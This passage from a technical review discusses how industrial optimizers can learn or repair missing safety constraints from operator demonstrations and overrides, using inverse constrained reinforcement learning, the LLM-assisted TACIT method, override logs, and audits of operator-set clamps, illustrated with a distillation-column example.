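The last assumption describes a plant poorly. A crew that always keeps the tank between 40 and 60 percent never runs it at 75 percent, so the algorithm would forbid 75 percent even if that level is safe. Qadri and colleagues note that several tasks together cover more of the safe states, which makes the assumption easier to meet.

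The researchers tested the result on a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle. One version of the car could change its speed and direction quickly, and the other responded weakly. They collected about 200 demonstrations for different starting points and goals, ran the multi-task algorithm, and compared the learned region with a tube they calculated separately. The region and the tube were similar for both cars, with some errors where demonstrations were sparse. The learned region was larger for the less agile car, although the obstacle was the same.

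In a very agile system, the tube is barely larger than the failure set. Qadri and colleagues point out that researchers often test on such systems, which can give the impression that ICRL recovers the failure set itself. Many process units take minutes or hours to respond, so the difference between the tube and the failure set could be large for them.

A limit learned from operators includes a margin for their reaction time. Suppose an optimizer can close a tank's valve within one minute and could safely let the level rise to 98 percent, but the limit learned from the operators is 90 percent. If the optimizer plans ahead to stay below 90 percent even during a surge, it will keep the level below 88 percent, which allows for reaction time twice. If the tank starts at 92 percent, the optimizer may find no acceptable plan.

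In the cases Qadri and colleagues analyse, the new controller behaves correctly, is overcautious in this way, or faces an unsolvable problem. It is never underprotected, because they assume that it plans ahead with a correct model of its own response. But some industrial optimizers check a setting only when they choose it. Suppose operators can react within one minute, so the learned limit is 98 percent, but the optimizer acts only every ten minutes. It could accept a level of 97 percent, and the tank could then overflow long before its next move.

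For future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest removing the effect of reaction time by learning a constraint from several systems that respond at different speeds and keeping only the states that every one of them forbids. For the tank, records from before and after a faster valve was installed might work. The method would still depend on good coverage, since a state that no crew ever needed to visit would stay forbidden.

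### Learning without unsafe data

The ICRL loop is awkward to run on a real plant because the learner has to try actions the experts avoid. In the first round, someone would have to run the column at F = 100 and S = 20 or rely on a simulator to predict the result. Some methods use stored records instead, but they still need examples of behaviour that may have broken the limit.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid both. Their method uses only safe expert records and works as follows:

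1. Train a model of how the system responds to actions.
2. Take a short stretch of the record, change the expert's actions at random, and let the model predict the next 24 steps.
3. Keep the altered runs that the model expects to earn more than the expert's, counting the value of where they end up.
4. Train the constraint to forbid those runs and permit the expert's.

If the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, any altered run that earns more must break a constraint at some point, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. On the column, the method might raise the feed from 90 to 94 in the model, calculate a higher profit and mark that setting as suspect, without having to flood the column. The method also applies the conditions for Lagrange multipliers to the expert's own actions. If moving in some direction would earn the expert more, the expert must already be at a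 limit that blocks the move.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions, which is the area they share divided by their combined area. The average was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the best earlier method, which also had 7,000 extra records that could include violations. For every method, the researchers counted the highest-scoring 15 percent of positions as unsafe, but an engineer at a plant wouldn't know what percentage to use.

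They also tested the method on five simulated robots with hidden limits on speed, position or joint movement. The table gives the average number of steps in violation out of 1,000:

| Robot and hidden limit | Earlier method | New method | New method with an estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
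| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

The new method reduced violations by 34.6 to 96.8 percent, although results varied a lot between repeated runs. The walker still broke its limit more than 7 percent of the time, a rate no plant could accept for flooding or overpressure. The test of the finished controllers was also not entirely free of unsafe data, because Zhang and colleagues kept the comparison equal by training the controllers on records that included poor runs, after filtering out the steps that the learned constraint forbade.

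Inferring a limit is easier when engineers already know its form and lack only the number. Zhang and colleagues did this from a single expert run per system. They recovered the exact size of the region a simulated drone had to avoid, and estimated a position limit of −3.0 as −2.98. On another robot with the same limit, their estimate was −2.05, which forbids much safe space. They link this error to the demonstrations being further from optimal.

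### When the assumed reward is wrong

All these methods explain behaviour relative to a reward, so if the reward is wrong, the inferred constraint will be too. Suppose customers will take only 90 units of the column's product, and the crew knows this but the engineers don't. The crew keeps the feed at 90, and the algorithm wrongly infers a cap on feed. When sales recover, the optimizer needlessly keeps the feed at 90.

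The reverse error is more dangerous. If the engineers wrongly believe that customers will take only 90 units, the assumed reward already explains the crew's feed, so the algorithm doesn't add a flooding limit. Once someone corrects the sales figure, the optimizer raises the feed to 100 and floods the column.

For the last column of the robot table, Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict it. Violations roughly doubled in the mildest case and rose almost sixfold in the worst, and the new method did worse than the earlier one on two of the five robots. The method depends on which small changes would increase the reward, and a network can predict these wrongly even when it predicts the size of the reward well. Training the network to match both the size and the slopes of the true reward reduced violations on all five robots, but a plant may not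 have those slopes.

Engineers could try to infer the reward and the constraint together, but Liu and colleagues warn that this makes the ambiguity worse, because infinitely many combinations can explain the same behaviour. Researchers have obtained unique answers by assuming that the reward and the constraint are both weighted sums of known features, but those answers depend on whether the list of features is complete.

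An optimizer may also behave differently depending on whether engineers record an avoided state as a constraint or as a penalty in the reward. Liu and colleagues describe an expert who takes a route worth 9 when a route worth 10 is available. Either a ban on the higher-value route or a penalty of 1.5 for using it would explain this choice. If conditions change and the expert's route is worth only 8, an optimizer with the ban still takes that route, but one with the penalty switches to the other, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty. If the expert was avoiding a hazard, the penalty no longer keeps the optimizer away from it.

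### Limits that behaviour cannot reveal

Plants often run in much the same way for months, so their records give these methods little information. A crew that always runs at F = 90 and S = 19 provides thousands of records but only one useful observation. More records at the same settings confirm what the crew does but don't narrow down why. Periods when the feed, price or equipment changed are much more informative, so engineers should look for them first.

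Records from several crews add variation, but they can also hide a limit. If ICRL treats every demonstration as safe and one careless crew opens a valve fully, it will learn no limit on that valve, even if four other crews never open it fully. Liu and colleagues describe a method that groups demonstrations by expert and then learns a constraint for each group. Engineers could then investigate why the groups differ.

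Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) can infer a limit only where experts gave up reward to stay away from it, so it misses hazards that operators had no reason to approach. For example, a column's trays start to weep at low vapour flows. If prices have always favoured running the column at full rate, neither the crew nor the learner operates at those flows, so comparing their behaviour cannot reveal this limit.

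ICRL also cannot detect an unsafe habit, such as the overfilling at Texas City, because it assumes that the experts respected the true constraint. It can only express limits in terms of the recorded variables. A crew may cut the steam because of a sound, but an algorithm given only flows and pressures will link the decision to whichever of them happened to change at the same time.

### A test on real production plans

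Most of this evidence comes from simulations. Kim and colleagues, Qadri and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues used simulated robots and vehicles, and Ren and colleagues used synthetic power systems. Liu and colleagues wrote in their 2024 survey that test beds for inverse constrained reinforcement learning were mostly simulated and that researchers had not studied real-world control extensively. In one of the more realistic tests, the task was to infer limits on speed and on the distance between cars from recorded traffic on German motorways.

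*Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study with the Dow Chemical Company, inferred objectives from real industrial decisions but took the constraints as known. It examined 70 historical plans for a plant that makes eight products in a fixed order on one production unit. Planners decide how long to make each product before switching to the next. The researchers interviewed a planner, listed seven costs that might matter, and used inverse optimization to find the weights that best explained the plans. They fitted the weights to 50 plans and tested them on the other 20, repeating this with five random splits.

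The fitted weight on the cost of holding stock, the obvious objective, was zero. A model that minimized only this cost predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept. The weights suggested that planners cared far more about avoiding shortages than surpluses and tried to keep production cycles a consistent length.

Dixit and colleagues turned their results into 11 statements about how planners think and checked them with an expert planner, who confirmed nine and rejected two. One rejected statement was that planners pay more attention to stock at the end of a production run than at the start; the planner said the opposite was true, if anything. When the researchers let the weights change over the planning period, the result reversed and agreed with the planner. The earlier model had fitted the data reasonably well, but its structure was wrong and its explanation was misleading.

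The other rejected statement is closer to an unwritten constraint. The weights implied that planners trade off idle time against better stock levels, but the planner said that they almost never leave the plant idle on purpose, even if stocks become expensive. In practice, this is nearly a hard rule. However, the historical plans contained a few short gaps that nobody could explain. A very high penalty on gaps would have contradicted those plans, so the fitted weight made idle time look like something planners would routinely trade off.

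A few unexplained exceptions in the records, perhaps from a faulty sensor or an emergency, could make a strict safety limit look like a mild preference. Before treating a limit inferred from past behaviour as soft, engineers should look up each exception and ask the people who were on shift what happened.

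## Repairing the model from operators' overrides

An override shows both what operators did and what they refused to do in the same conditions. In the column example, a log might show that the optimizer recommended a feed F of 100 and steam S of 20, and that the operator entered 90 and 19 instead. A demonstration would contain only the settings the operator entered, so an engineer using inverse optimization would have to assume a reward and calculate what the crew passed up. Overrides also tend to come from the most useful part of the operating range, because an optimizer that lacks a limit keeps recommending settings beyond it.

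### One correction, several explanations

A single override fits many repairs. In the motor example from Bouscary and colleagues, the model maximizes 2x + 5y, where x is the number of motors and y is the number of machines, subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4. The model's plan is (0, 3), and the user changes it to (2, 2). The missing rule is x ≥ y, but a cap of two machines or a minimum of two motors would also make (2, 2) the best plan. So would lowering the value of a machine from 5 to anything more than 2 and less than 4, without adding a rule.

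A correction under different conditions eliminates some of these explanations. If the manufacturer doubles both capacities, to 20 and 8, the faulty model recommends (1, 6), and the candidate repairs no longer agree:

| Candidate repair | Best plan, original capacities | Best plan, doubled capacities |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ y | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |
| y ≤ 2 | (2, 2) | (6, 2) |
| x ≥ 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 5) |
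| A machine is worth 2.5 | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |

A user who corrects the new plan to (4, 4) rules out the second and third repairs. To tell the other two apart, the manufacturer could restore the original capacities and raise only the limit on x + y, from 4 to 5. Under the repair that adds x ≥ y, the best plan is still (2, 2), but under the repair that values a machine at 2.5, it is (5, 0), all motors and no machines.

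Most engineers would choose x ≥ y without waiting for more corrections, because they know that a machine needs a motor. The numbers don't contain that knowledge, so Bouscary and colleagues get it from a language model.

### How TACIT repairs a model

Their system, TACIT, starts with the faulty model and a set of cases. Each case contains the conditions, the model's plan and the plan the user adopted, which may be the same. TACIT then works as follows:

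1. It deletes every written constraint that an adopted plan breaks.
2. It searches for cuts. A cut is a linear inequality that every adopted plan satisfies and at least one of the model's plans violates.
3. A language model turns each cut into a readable rule and suggests how widely the rule applies.
4. The language model also proposes templates, which are rules with some numbers left blank and sometimes with new variables. An optimization fills in the numbers.
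5. For each candidate repair, another optimization adjusts the weights in the objective.
6. TACIT keeps a candidate only if it explains more of the cases than the current model does. It repeats the search up to five times.

The search for cuts maximizes

(1/N) Σ zᵢ − ρ × (number of nonzero coefficients) + ε × margin

Here N is the number of cases, and zᵢ is 1 if the cut excludes the model's plan in case i and 0 otherwise. The margin measures how clearly the cut excludes those plans, and ε is small enough that it only breaks ties. A high ρ favours short rules. TACIT starts with a high value and keeps halving it, which allows longer cuts that exclude more plans.

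Raw cuts can be too narrow. In a staffing problem where employees 3 and 5 could never work on the same day, the search found a cut that covered only day 7, and the language model extended it to every day. Templates add structure that a cut cannot express. For a company that ships goods in fixed batches, the language model proposed a variable for the number of batches and left the batch size blank. The optimization then found the true batch size of 2.

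A candidate explains a correction if

γ(adopted) ≤ Δ and γ(rejected) ≥ γ(adopted) + δ

where γ is the fraction by which a plan falls short of the best plan under the candidate model, or 1 if the candidate forbids the plan. Δ and δ are small tolerances. The language model therefore only makes suggestions, which TACIT tests against the corrections. But this test can't settle what the corrections leave open. In the motor example, the rule x ≥ y gives the rejected plan a γ of 1, and a machine value of 3 gives it a γ of 0.1. The adopted plan's γ is 0 under both, so both repairs pass if δ is below 0.1.

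The first step would be risky on a plant. It makes sense when a written limit is too strict, as in one test case where the model understated the capacity of some facilities. But if an operator broke a genuine safety limit during an emergency, or a faulty meter made it look that way, TACIT would delete the limit. Engineers should protect safety limits from deletion and investigate any record that appears to violate them.

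The preference for short rules can also lead the search to the wrong constraints. With the ordinary feed, the column's operators change (100, 20) to (90, 19). With the feed that is harder to separate, which needs S ≥ 0.3F, the optimizer recommends (100, 30) and they change it to (77, 23.5). The shortest cut that excludes both recommendations is F ≤ 90. The optimizer would then run the second feed at (90, 27), so the search would continue and could add S ≤ 23.5. Under these two caps, both corrections are within 2 percent of the best calculated profit, and TACIT would stop if Δ were at least that large. But these are the same wrong caps that fitted the crew's past behaviour, and they let the column flood when a third kind of feed arrives. A language model might use the fact that flooding depends on the combined load to propose F + kS ≤ c instead, leaving the optimization to fit k and c.

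### TACIT's results

Bouscary and colleagues tested TACIT on 38 faulty models from nine classes of problem, including delivery routing, staffing and production planning. They gave it 128 cases for each model. A repair succeeded if its plans satisfied the true constraints and came within 1 percent of the best value in all 256 new cases.

With GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest of the three language models tested, at least one of five attempts succeeded for 78.9 percent of the faulty optimization models, compared with 60.5 percent when the language model rewrote the optimization model by itself. The success rates per attempt were 64.2 and 46.8 percent, respectively. These rates are more relevant to a plant, where engineers don't have the correct model and so can't tell which of five attempts succeeded. On average, 12 percent of the repaired models' plans for new cases still broke the true constraints,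 down from 54 percent before the repair.

Combining cuts and templates works better than using either alone. With a weaker language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cuts alone succeeded in 14.7 percent of attempts. Templates alone succeeded in 21.1 percent when the language model guessed the numbers and in 41.1 percent when an optimization fitted them. The full system succeeded in 45.3 percent. Increasing the number of cases from 128 to 256 did not help.

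Bouscary and colleagues describe test cases about matters such as batch sizes, delivery distances and which employees can work together, but none about safety limits. TACIT also repairs only linear models, with or without whole-number variables, whereas many plant limits are nonlinear or depend on how long a condition lasts.

Bouscary and colleagues also simulated the corrections. They produced them by solving the correct model, so each one was the best possible plan. A real operator who sees (100, 20) might cut the feed to 90 and leave the steam alone. That stops the flooding but earns 820, 4.9 percent less than the best safe settings. When the researchers made the corrections up to 5 percent worse than the best plan, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 45.3 to 40.5 percent, which suggests that TACIT can tolerate corrections that fall this far short of the best plan.

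### Learning to predict the planner's changes

An older approach predicts what planners will change without trying to recover the rule behind it. Hewitt and Frejinger (2020), in *Data-driven optimization model customization*, wanted software companies to be able to sell one general planning model to many customers, each with its own business rules. Bayani, Adulyasak and Rousseau (2024), in *Learning and modeling implicit constraints in optimization models through decision trees*, describe the method in three steps. The company writes the general model, trains a linear regression for each decision on past pairs of recommended and executed plans, and adds the predictions to the model as soft constraints:

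maximize r(x) − c Σ |xᵢ − fᵢ(x)|

Here r(x) is the original objective, and fᵢ(x) is the value the planner would probably give decision i after seeing plan x. The penalty is zero when the planner would leave the plan unchanged, so the optimizer searches for a profitable plan that needs no correction. Bayani and colleagues replaced the regressions with decision trees, which can represent if-then rules. The trees generally worked better, especially when some decisions were whole numbers. Both teams tested their methods on simulated data.

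*Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* applies the idea to a Canadian forestry company with about 110 lorries, more than 900 forest blocks and 50 mills. Planners there spent one to two hours a day adjusting the recommended routes. The new system uses a regression, a decision tree and a neural network to predict whether each possible trip will appear in the executed plan. For each trip, it uses the prediction with the highest confidence. It then adds λ to the plan's cost for each unit of deviation from these predictions.

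The company's planners did not always log their changes, and the executed plans reflected both lasting rules and reactions to closed roads and broken equipment. The researchers therefore asked the planners which kinds of rule they applied most often, chose five, and generated adjusted plans by computer. One rule kept certain lorries away from a certain block, and another banned deliveries to some mills after a given time. The planners confirmed that the adjusted plans were realistic, but the test doesn't show whether the system could find a rule in the planners' actual changes.

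With λ high enough, the system's plans obeyed the hidden rules in every test week. The researchers point out that this follows from the penalty, because any predictor better than chance will then penalize violations enough to prevent them. The extra cost compared with a model that contains the true rules is more informative. It was 0.04 to 1.33 percent for single rules and 1.64 percent for all five together.

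Bouscary and colleagues ran the regression and decision-tree versions of the method on their own 38 faulty models, and neither repaired any of them. With the regression, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 256 increased the share of plans that met the hidden constraints from 51 to 62 percent, but the share that came close to the best plan fell from 13 to 1 percent. The penalty pulled the plans towards typical ones. Several of the forestry rules ban particular trips, and such bans may be easier to predict.

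Bouscary and colleagues also prove that this method cannot repair some errors, even with extra constraints, if it treats the predictions as strict requirements. Their proof also applies to a valve that can move one step down, stay put or move one step up, where each move causes a little wear that the model leaves out. When prices strongly favour a move in either direction, the valve should move, so the repaired model must permit both moves. When prices favour neither direction, the valve should stay put to avoid the wear. But the model then rates all three options equally, and restricting the valve's position cannot add the missing cost.

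### When profit outweighs the penalty

A penalty on departures from past practice is suitable for a preference, which a large enough saving should outweigh, but not for a safety limit. The system can't distinguish which of the two it has learned. Planners may keep lorries off a route because they dislike it or because a bridge there can't carry a loaded lorry, and the executed plans could look the same in either case.

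On the column, a penalty proportional to the change in settings can also fail without warning:

maximize 10F − 4S − λ(|F − 90| + |S − 19|)

With λ = 12, an extra unit of feed earns 10 but incurs a penalty of 12, so the optimizer stays at the operators' settings. If a higher product price raises the earnings per unit of feed to 14, the optimizer increases the feed to 95, where the purity limit stops it. F + 3S is then 152 and the column floods. The settings don't move until the earnings pass 12, so years of safe operation would not reveal that the protection depended on the price. With a squared penalty, like the one for unfamiliar actions, the settings would at least drift as prices rose.

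The forestry researchers recommend choosing the smallest λ that meets a target, such as no violations in 95 percent of historical cases, and keeping it. This avoids needless cost when the rules are preferences, but for a safety limit it would accept violations in up to 5 percent of cases and set the penalty using past prices. They also propose retraining the predictors every week on the most recent months of plans. A rule that matters only during the spring thaw could then disappear from the training data before the next spring.

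A very large λ would prevent most of these violations, but it would enforce the predictor's mistakes just as strictly. It is better to use the prediction to decide what to investigate. If planners keep removing the same kind of trip, an engineer can ask them why and, if the reason is safety, write the rule as a hard limit with a back-off, which holds regardless of prices.

### Why people override recommendations

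Unlike simulated overrides, real ones often lack a good reason. California ISO, which runs most of California's electricity grid, publishes an unusually clear record of its overrides. Its market software chooses which power stations run, and operators can overrule it with an instruction called an exceptional dispatch. According to California ISO's *Section 10 Market Manual Adjustment*, they do this mainly to manage constraints missing from the software, and they log a reason each time. In January 2026, these instructions covered 156,062 megawatt-hours. Planned transmission outages accounted for 68.5 percent, tests of generating units for 15.9 percent and voltage support for 8.7 percent.

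The reasons for overrides matter when repairing the model. Software given only the changes might treat a certain power station as necessary to the grid when operators were only testing it. California ISO also permits manual dispatch to reverse an earlier instruction that is no longer optimal, which doesn't indicate a missing limit. Operators also adjust limits on power lines when actual flows differ from calculated ones. In those cases, the software already includes the limit, but its flow prediction is wrong.

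Recurring overrides have led to a permanent repair at least once. California ISO's *Minimum Online Commitment Constraint* (2010) announced a constraint that keeps a minimum amount of generation online, partly to reduce the need for operators' overrides, called exceptional dispatches. The requirement was already in written operating procedures but not in the optimizer's model. People identified the requirement and wrote the constraint. A California ISO procedure that took effect in May 2026 still included it.

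Overrides are much harder to interpret when operators' reasons aren't logged. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, studied 9,370 suggestions that customer-support staff rejected over four days. From samples, they estimated that 43.2 percent of the suggestions were wrong, while 37.2 percent were acceptable but staff preferred something else. One of the smallest groups, at 6.9 percent, was the closest equivalent to an unwritten constraint. These rejections involved limits of the system, such as information that staff had but the software did not.

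These mixed motives affected what the software could learn. When Borovkov and colleagues added the staff's corrections to the training data as examples to imitate, accuracy on difficult cases rose from 14.9 to 25.7 percent, with almost no loss on ordinary ones. When they instead trained the software to prefer each correction over the suggestion it replaced, accuracy on ordinary cases fell by 6 to 7 percentage points. They suspect this was partly because many of the rejected suggestions were acceptable. TACIT similarly assumes that a user changes a plan only when the new one is strictly better.

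Workers elsewhere also override for both good and bad reasons. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, analysed almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain. Bakers overruled the forecasts partly because of what they could see and sense, and partly out of concerns about craft that had little to do with profit. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that packers in Alibaba's warehouses departed from the software's instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. Some had better information, and others wanted to avoid a complicated packing job. Once the researchers had built the expected departures into the software, packers switched to a larger box for 23.8 percent of the targeted packages instead of 29.5 percent. Adjusting the software to fit workers' habits works well when the worst result is wasted space in a box.

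Overrides can also make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of judges making bail decisions did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. An operator has an advantage over a judge when the result appears quickly, as flooding does, but may never find out whether an override helped with a slow problem like corrosion.

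Operators also override controllers because they distrust them, in drug manufacturing as elsewhere, according to *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025). The system in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) tries to reduce distrust by making smaller moves. Half the weight in its score for the controller's choices depends on how far they move the setpoints, because operators override recommendations they don't trust. This should reduce overrides due to surprise, but small moves can add up, as they do when engineers keep re-centring a narrow range, and operators may not object to any single move.

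Operators sometimes correct a symptom as well. An operator who sees the column flooding at a feed of 88 may cut the feed to 80, although the real problem is dirt blocking the trays. The correction is sensible that day, but a permanent cap of 80 would remain in the model after the next cleaning. Borovkov and colleagues suggest standard reason codes for rejected suggestions. For a column, a short list would cover most cases:

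| Reason for the override | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The settings would cross a limit that the model lacks | Find the limit's exact form and add it |
| The plant doesn't respond as predicted | Correct the model of the plant |
| Equipment or a sensor is faulty | Add a temporary limit and repair the fault |
| A test or an outage is under way | Add a limit with an end date |
| The operator prefers another way of working | Discuss it with several crews |
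| The move looks strange | Explain it or simulate it before deciding |

A reason code is only the operator's own explanation, and a busy operator may pick the first one on the list. Engineers should ask about a sample of overrides within a day or two, while the operator still remembers the details. They should also hesitate to discard an override as a preference, because the plant never ran at the rejected settings and its data won't show whether the operator was right.

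### Dangerous recommendations that nobody overrides

An operator who accepts a recommendation may have checked it carefully or barely looked at it. TACIT treats both as approval, and a cut must permit every plan that users adopted. On a day when the column's pump can deliver only 95, the optimizer recommends a feed of 95 and steam of 19, so F + 3S is 152. If a busy operator accepts this plan even once, the search has to reject the true limit of 150 because it would exclude that plan, no matter how many overrides support the limit.

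Even careful operators will accept a few dangerous recommendations. If they miss 5 percent of them, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that they catch 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A repair method for plants should therefore allow a true limit to conflict with a few accepted recommendations, and give more weight to those that someone is known to have reviewed.

The rate of misses probably rises as people come to rely on the software. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarizes earlier research on this problem. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. Later researchers described automation bias, in which people follow a recommendation instead of staying alert. People rely less on the software if they must decide before they see its recommendation, although they like such designs less.

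That finding suggests a way to collect better overrides. A few times a week, the control system could hide the recommendation until the operator has entered the settings they would choose. A large difference between the two would prompt a conversation, even if the operator would normally have accepted the recommendation. Doing this only a few times a week should keep it tolerable for the crew.

Overrides also become less detailed when an optimizer moves from advisory mode to direct control. In advisory mode, each override includes both the optimizer's rejected settings and the ones the operator chose instead. Under direct control, the operator may only switch the optimizer off or clamp a variable. Engineers can recover some of the lost information by saving the optimizer's last settings and the operator's settings over the following hour.

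### Loss of practice

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes long periods of monitoring as a new challenge for operators in highly automated plants. Monitoring gives them less practice at controlling the plant themselves. An operator who joined ENEOS Materials after the learned policy took over the butadiene column's two valves may never have adjusted those valves by hand and seen how the column responds, and may not recognize the early signs that a more experienced colleague would act on.

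As a result, a falling number of overrides may mean either that engineers have added the missing limits or that operators have lost the knowledge or the confidence to object. Anyone who measures progress only by the count can't tell which has happened. *Managing the unexpected* also notes that researchers have rarely used plants' records of operator actions to predict errors, so little is known about how quickly operators lose this kind of knowledge in a control room.

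The best time to collect overrides is therefore the first few years, while the crew still includes people who ran the unit by hand. Engineers should write down the reasons then, because an unexplained correction will be much harder to interpret once the operator who made it has retired. Regular shifts under manual control, or on a simulator, would help later operators keep the skill of running the unit by hand. Operators can learn only the limits that somebody has built into the simulator, so new operators trained on one based on the optimizer's own model would learn to accept a feed of 100 and steam of 20.

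## Auditing an optimizer for missing constraints

An audit aims to find limits missing from the optimizer's model before the plant crosses them. The model contains no trace of a missing limit, so auditors have to combine evidence from the model, the plant's records and the people who run the plant. Engineers already use several of the checks below separately, but the full sequence is an untested proposal.

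| Check | Input | Output | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the limits that stop the optimizer | The optimizer's model and current conditions | Active limits and their multipliers | Limits the model lacks, unless somebody notices their absence |
| Compare plans with past operation | Recommended settings and plant records | Settings, combinations and durations that are new to the plant | Dangers in familiar conditions |
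| Optimize hard in simulation | The optimizer, a simulator, and extreme prices and conditions | Extreme plans for operators to criticize | Dangers that neither the simulator nor the reviewers know about |
| Run in advisory mode | Live recommendations | Refusals, with reasons | Conditions that don't arise, and bad advice that operators accept |
| Repeat after a change | The change and the previous audit | Differences in active limits and settings | Gradual changes, and changes nobody reports |

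### Listing the limits that stop the optimizer

Auditors start by solving the optimizer's problem for current conditions and listing each active limit with its multiplier, the extra profit that relaxing the limit by one unit would bring. For the distillation column without its flooding limit, the only active limits are pump capacity, with a multiplier of 9.2, and purity, with a multiplier of 4.

They then ask an operator, "If you pushed for more profit, would these be the first things to stop you?" An experienced operator would answer that the column floods before the pump reaches its maximum. The flooding limit can't appear on the list, but the list is short enough for somebody to notice it's missing. The short list matters on a large unit. The model behind the catalytic cracker's controller at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia has 108 variables, according to Elnawawi and colleagues,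 and few people could review every limit on them at once.

Engineers can also compare the list with the one they expected. When they commission a controller, they pair each critical controlled variable with the manipulated variable that mainly controls it. Elnawawi and colleagues explain that these pairs show which constraints are active in normal operation. If a limit that normally stops the optimizer no longer does, someone may have loosened it, or the plant may now reach another limit first. This comparison won't reveal a limit that was already missing at commissioning, because the expected list will lack it too.

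### A refinery tool that ranks tightened limits

In *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024) automated a version of this check to find limits tightened by operators that were costing the plant money. They studied the distillation column of a refinery's catalytic cracker. Its MPC controller handles 47 variables. Of these, 19 controlled and 10 manipulated variables each have a high and a low limit, for a total of 58 limits.

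Each limit has a value in the controller's technical documentation and a current value, which operators can change. Operators usually tighten a limit to steady the plant during a disturbance and should restore it afterwards. If they forget, the tighter limit continues to reduce profit.

The researchers built a simplified copy of the controller's optimization that considers only steady operation. They solved it with the operators' current limits and recorded the active ones and their multipliers. Because a multiplier is exact only for very small changes, they also solved the problem again with each tightened limit at its documented value. This gives the average loss per unit:

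loss per unit = (J_current − J_documented) / (current limit − documented limit)

Here J is the cost that the controller minimizes. The researchers applied both methods to 48 hours of data, one point per hour, and described one of those points in detail. Eight of the 58 limits were active. They set one aside because the plant was already beyond it, and ranked the other seven by multiplier. Four were at their documented values, so the tool recommended keeping them. Operators had tightened the other three, and the tool recommended restoring all of them:

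| Limit | Current value | Documented value | Loss per unit | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 20, high | 368 | 369 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Variable 8, high | 316 | 326 | 9,999 | 99,990 |
| Variable 1, high | 191.5 | 195 | 93.2 | 326 |

The last column multiplies the loss per unit by the size of the change. The tool ranks variable 20 first, but variable 8 accounts for ten times as much loss. The tool also plots the total loss over time, which is a better guide to where an engineer should start.

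The cost J includes penalties for breaking soft limits, so these losses may not be amounts of money. The multiplier of a soft limit can't exceed its penalty, so a figure as round as 9,999 may be a penalty an engineer chose.

The two methods ranked the limits in the same order at every point in the 48 hours. At the point in the table, they disagreed only on variable 1, whose multiplier was 100 instead of 93.2. The operators had moved the three limits by only about 0.3 to 3 percent, and Vargan and colleagues expect that larger changes could alter the ranking. The refinery uses the procedure, which takes about seven seconds per analysis.

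Operators restored the limit on variable 20 themselves after 12 hours. The researchers recommend a closer look at the other two.

### When a clamp is the only record of a hazard

The refinery procedure does not include asking operators why they tightened a limit. This omission is dangerous because a tightened limit that costs money may be the only record of a safety constraint.

Suppose again that operators have clamped the column's feed at 90 because they have seen the column flood, while the documented limit is still 100. A tool of this kind would calculate that the clamp costs 9.2 per unit, or 92 in total, and would recommend restoring the limit to 100, which would flood the column again.

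The ranking makes this worse because it lists the most expensive clamps first, whatever their purpose. A clamp that protects the plant from flooding at full production will often be near the top.

Engineers should therefore ask for the reason before relaxing a clamp. They can look up when it was set and by whom, read the shift log, and check what the plant was doing in the hours before. They should then ask the operator who set it what would happen without it, and put the same question to another crew. What they do next depends on the answer:

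- If the clamp replaces a missing limit, they should add that limit to the model first. On the column, this means adding F + 3S ≤ 150 with a back-off, and only then releasing the feed.
- If the cause was a temporary disturbance or a faulty sensor, they can release the clamp once they have confirmed that the problem is over.
- If the clamp is a habit, they can relax it in small steps while an operator watches.
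- If nobody remembers the reason, they should keep the clamp until a hazard study has considered what it might prevent.

The multipliers still show which clamps to ask about first and how much it costs to wait for an answer. At a loss of 92 an hour, for example, a week's delay would cost at most 15,456, which managers can weigh against the damage from a flooded column. It would be easier to have the control system request a reason and an expiry date whenever someone sets a clamp. The expiry date should only prompt a review, not release the clamp automatically, since the hazard may still be there.

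Vargan and colleagues note that operators sometimes loosen limits as well. Auditors should list every limit that is looser than its documented value, even if it is inactive, because the optimizer may use the extra room when prices change.

### Comparing the optimizer's plans with past operation

Auditors can find unfamiliar settings by running the optimizer on the past year's conditions and comparing its recommendations with what the plant did. They should check combinations of variables as well as each variable separately.

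For example, the column's crew runs at a feed of 90 and steam of 19 with one raw material, and at 77 and 23.5 with another. For a third material, the optimizer recommends 90 and 22.5. Both flows are within their past ranges, but feed plus 2.89 times steam is 144.9 at the two past settings and 155 at the new one. Whenever a recommendation lies outside the convex hull of past settings, at least one such weighted sum is higher there than at any past setting, and a linear program can find it. Auditors can then ask operators whether they have ever run with this much feed and this much steam together.

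They should also compare durations, rates and counts, such as hours above a given temperature, the speed of heating, and motor starts per day.

This check can produce a long list if the plant has always run in much the same way. In the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues found that the old rule-based controller kept repeating many of the same actions throughout its records, so almost any different action would have counted as new. Auditors can start with the unfamiliar settings that promise the most extra profit, since operators had the strongest incentive to try those and may have had a reason to avoid them.

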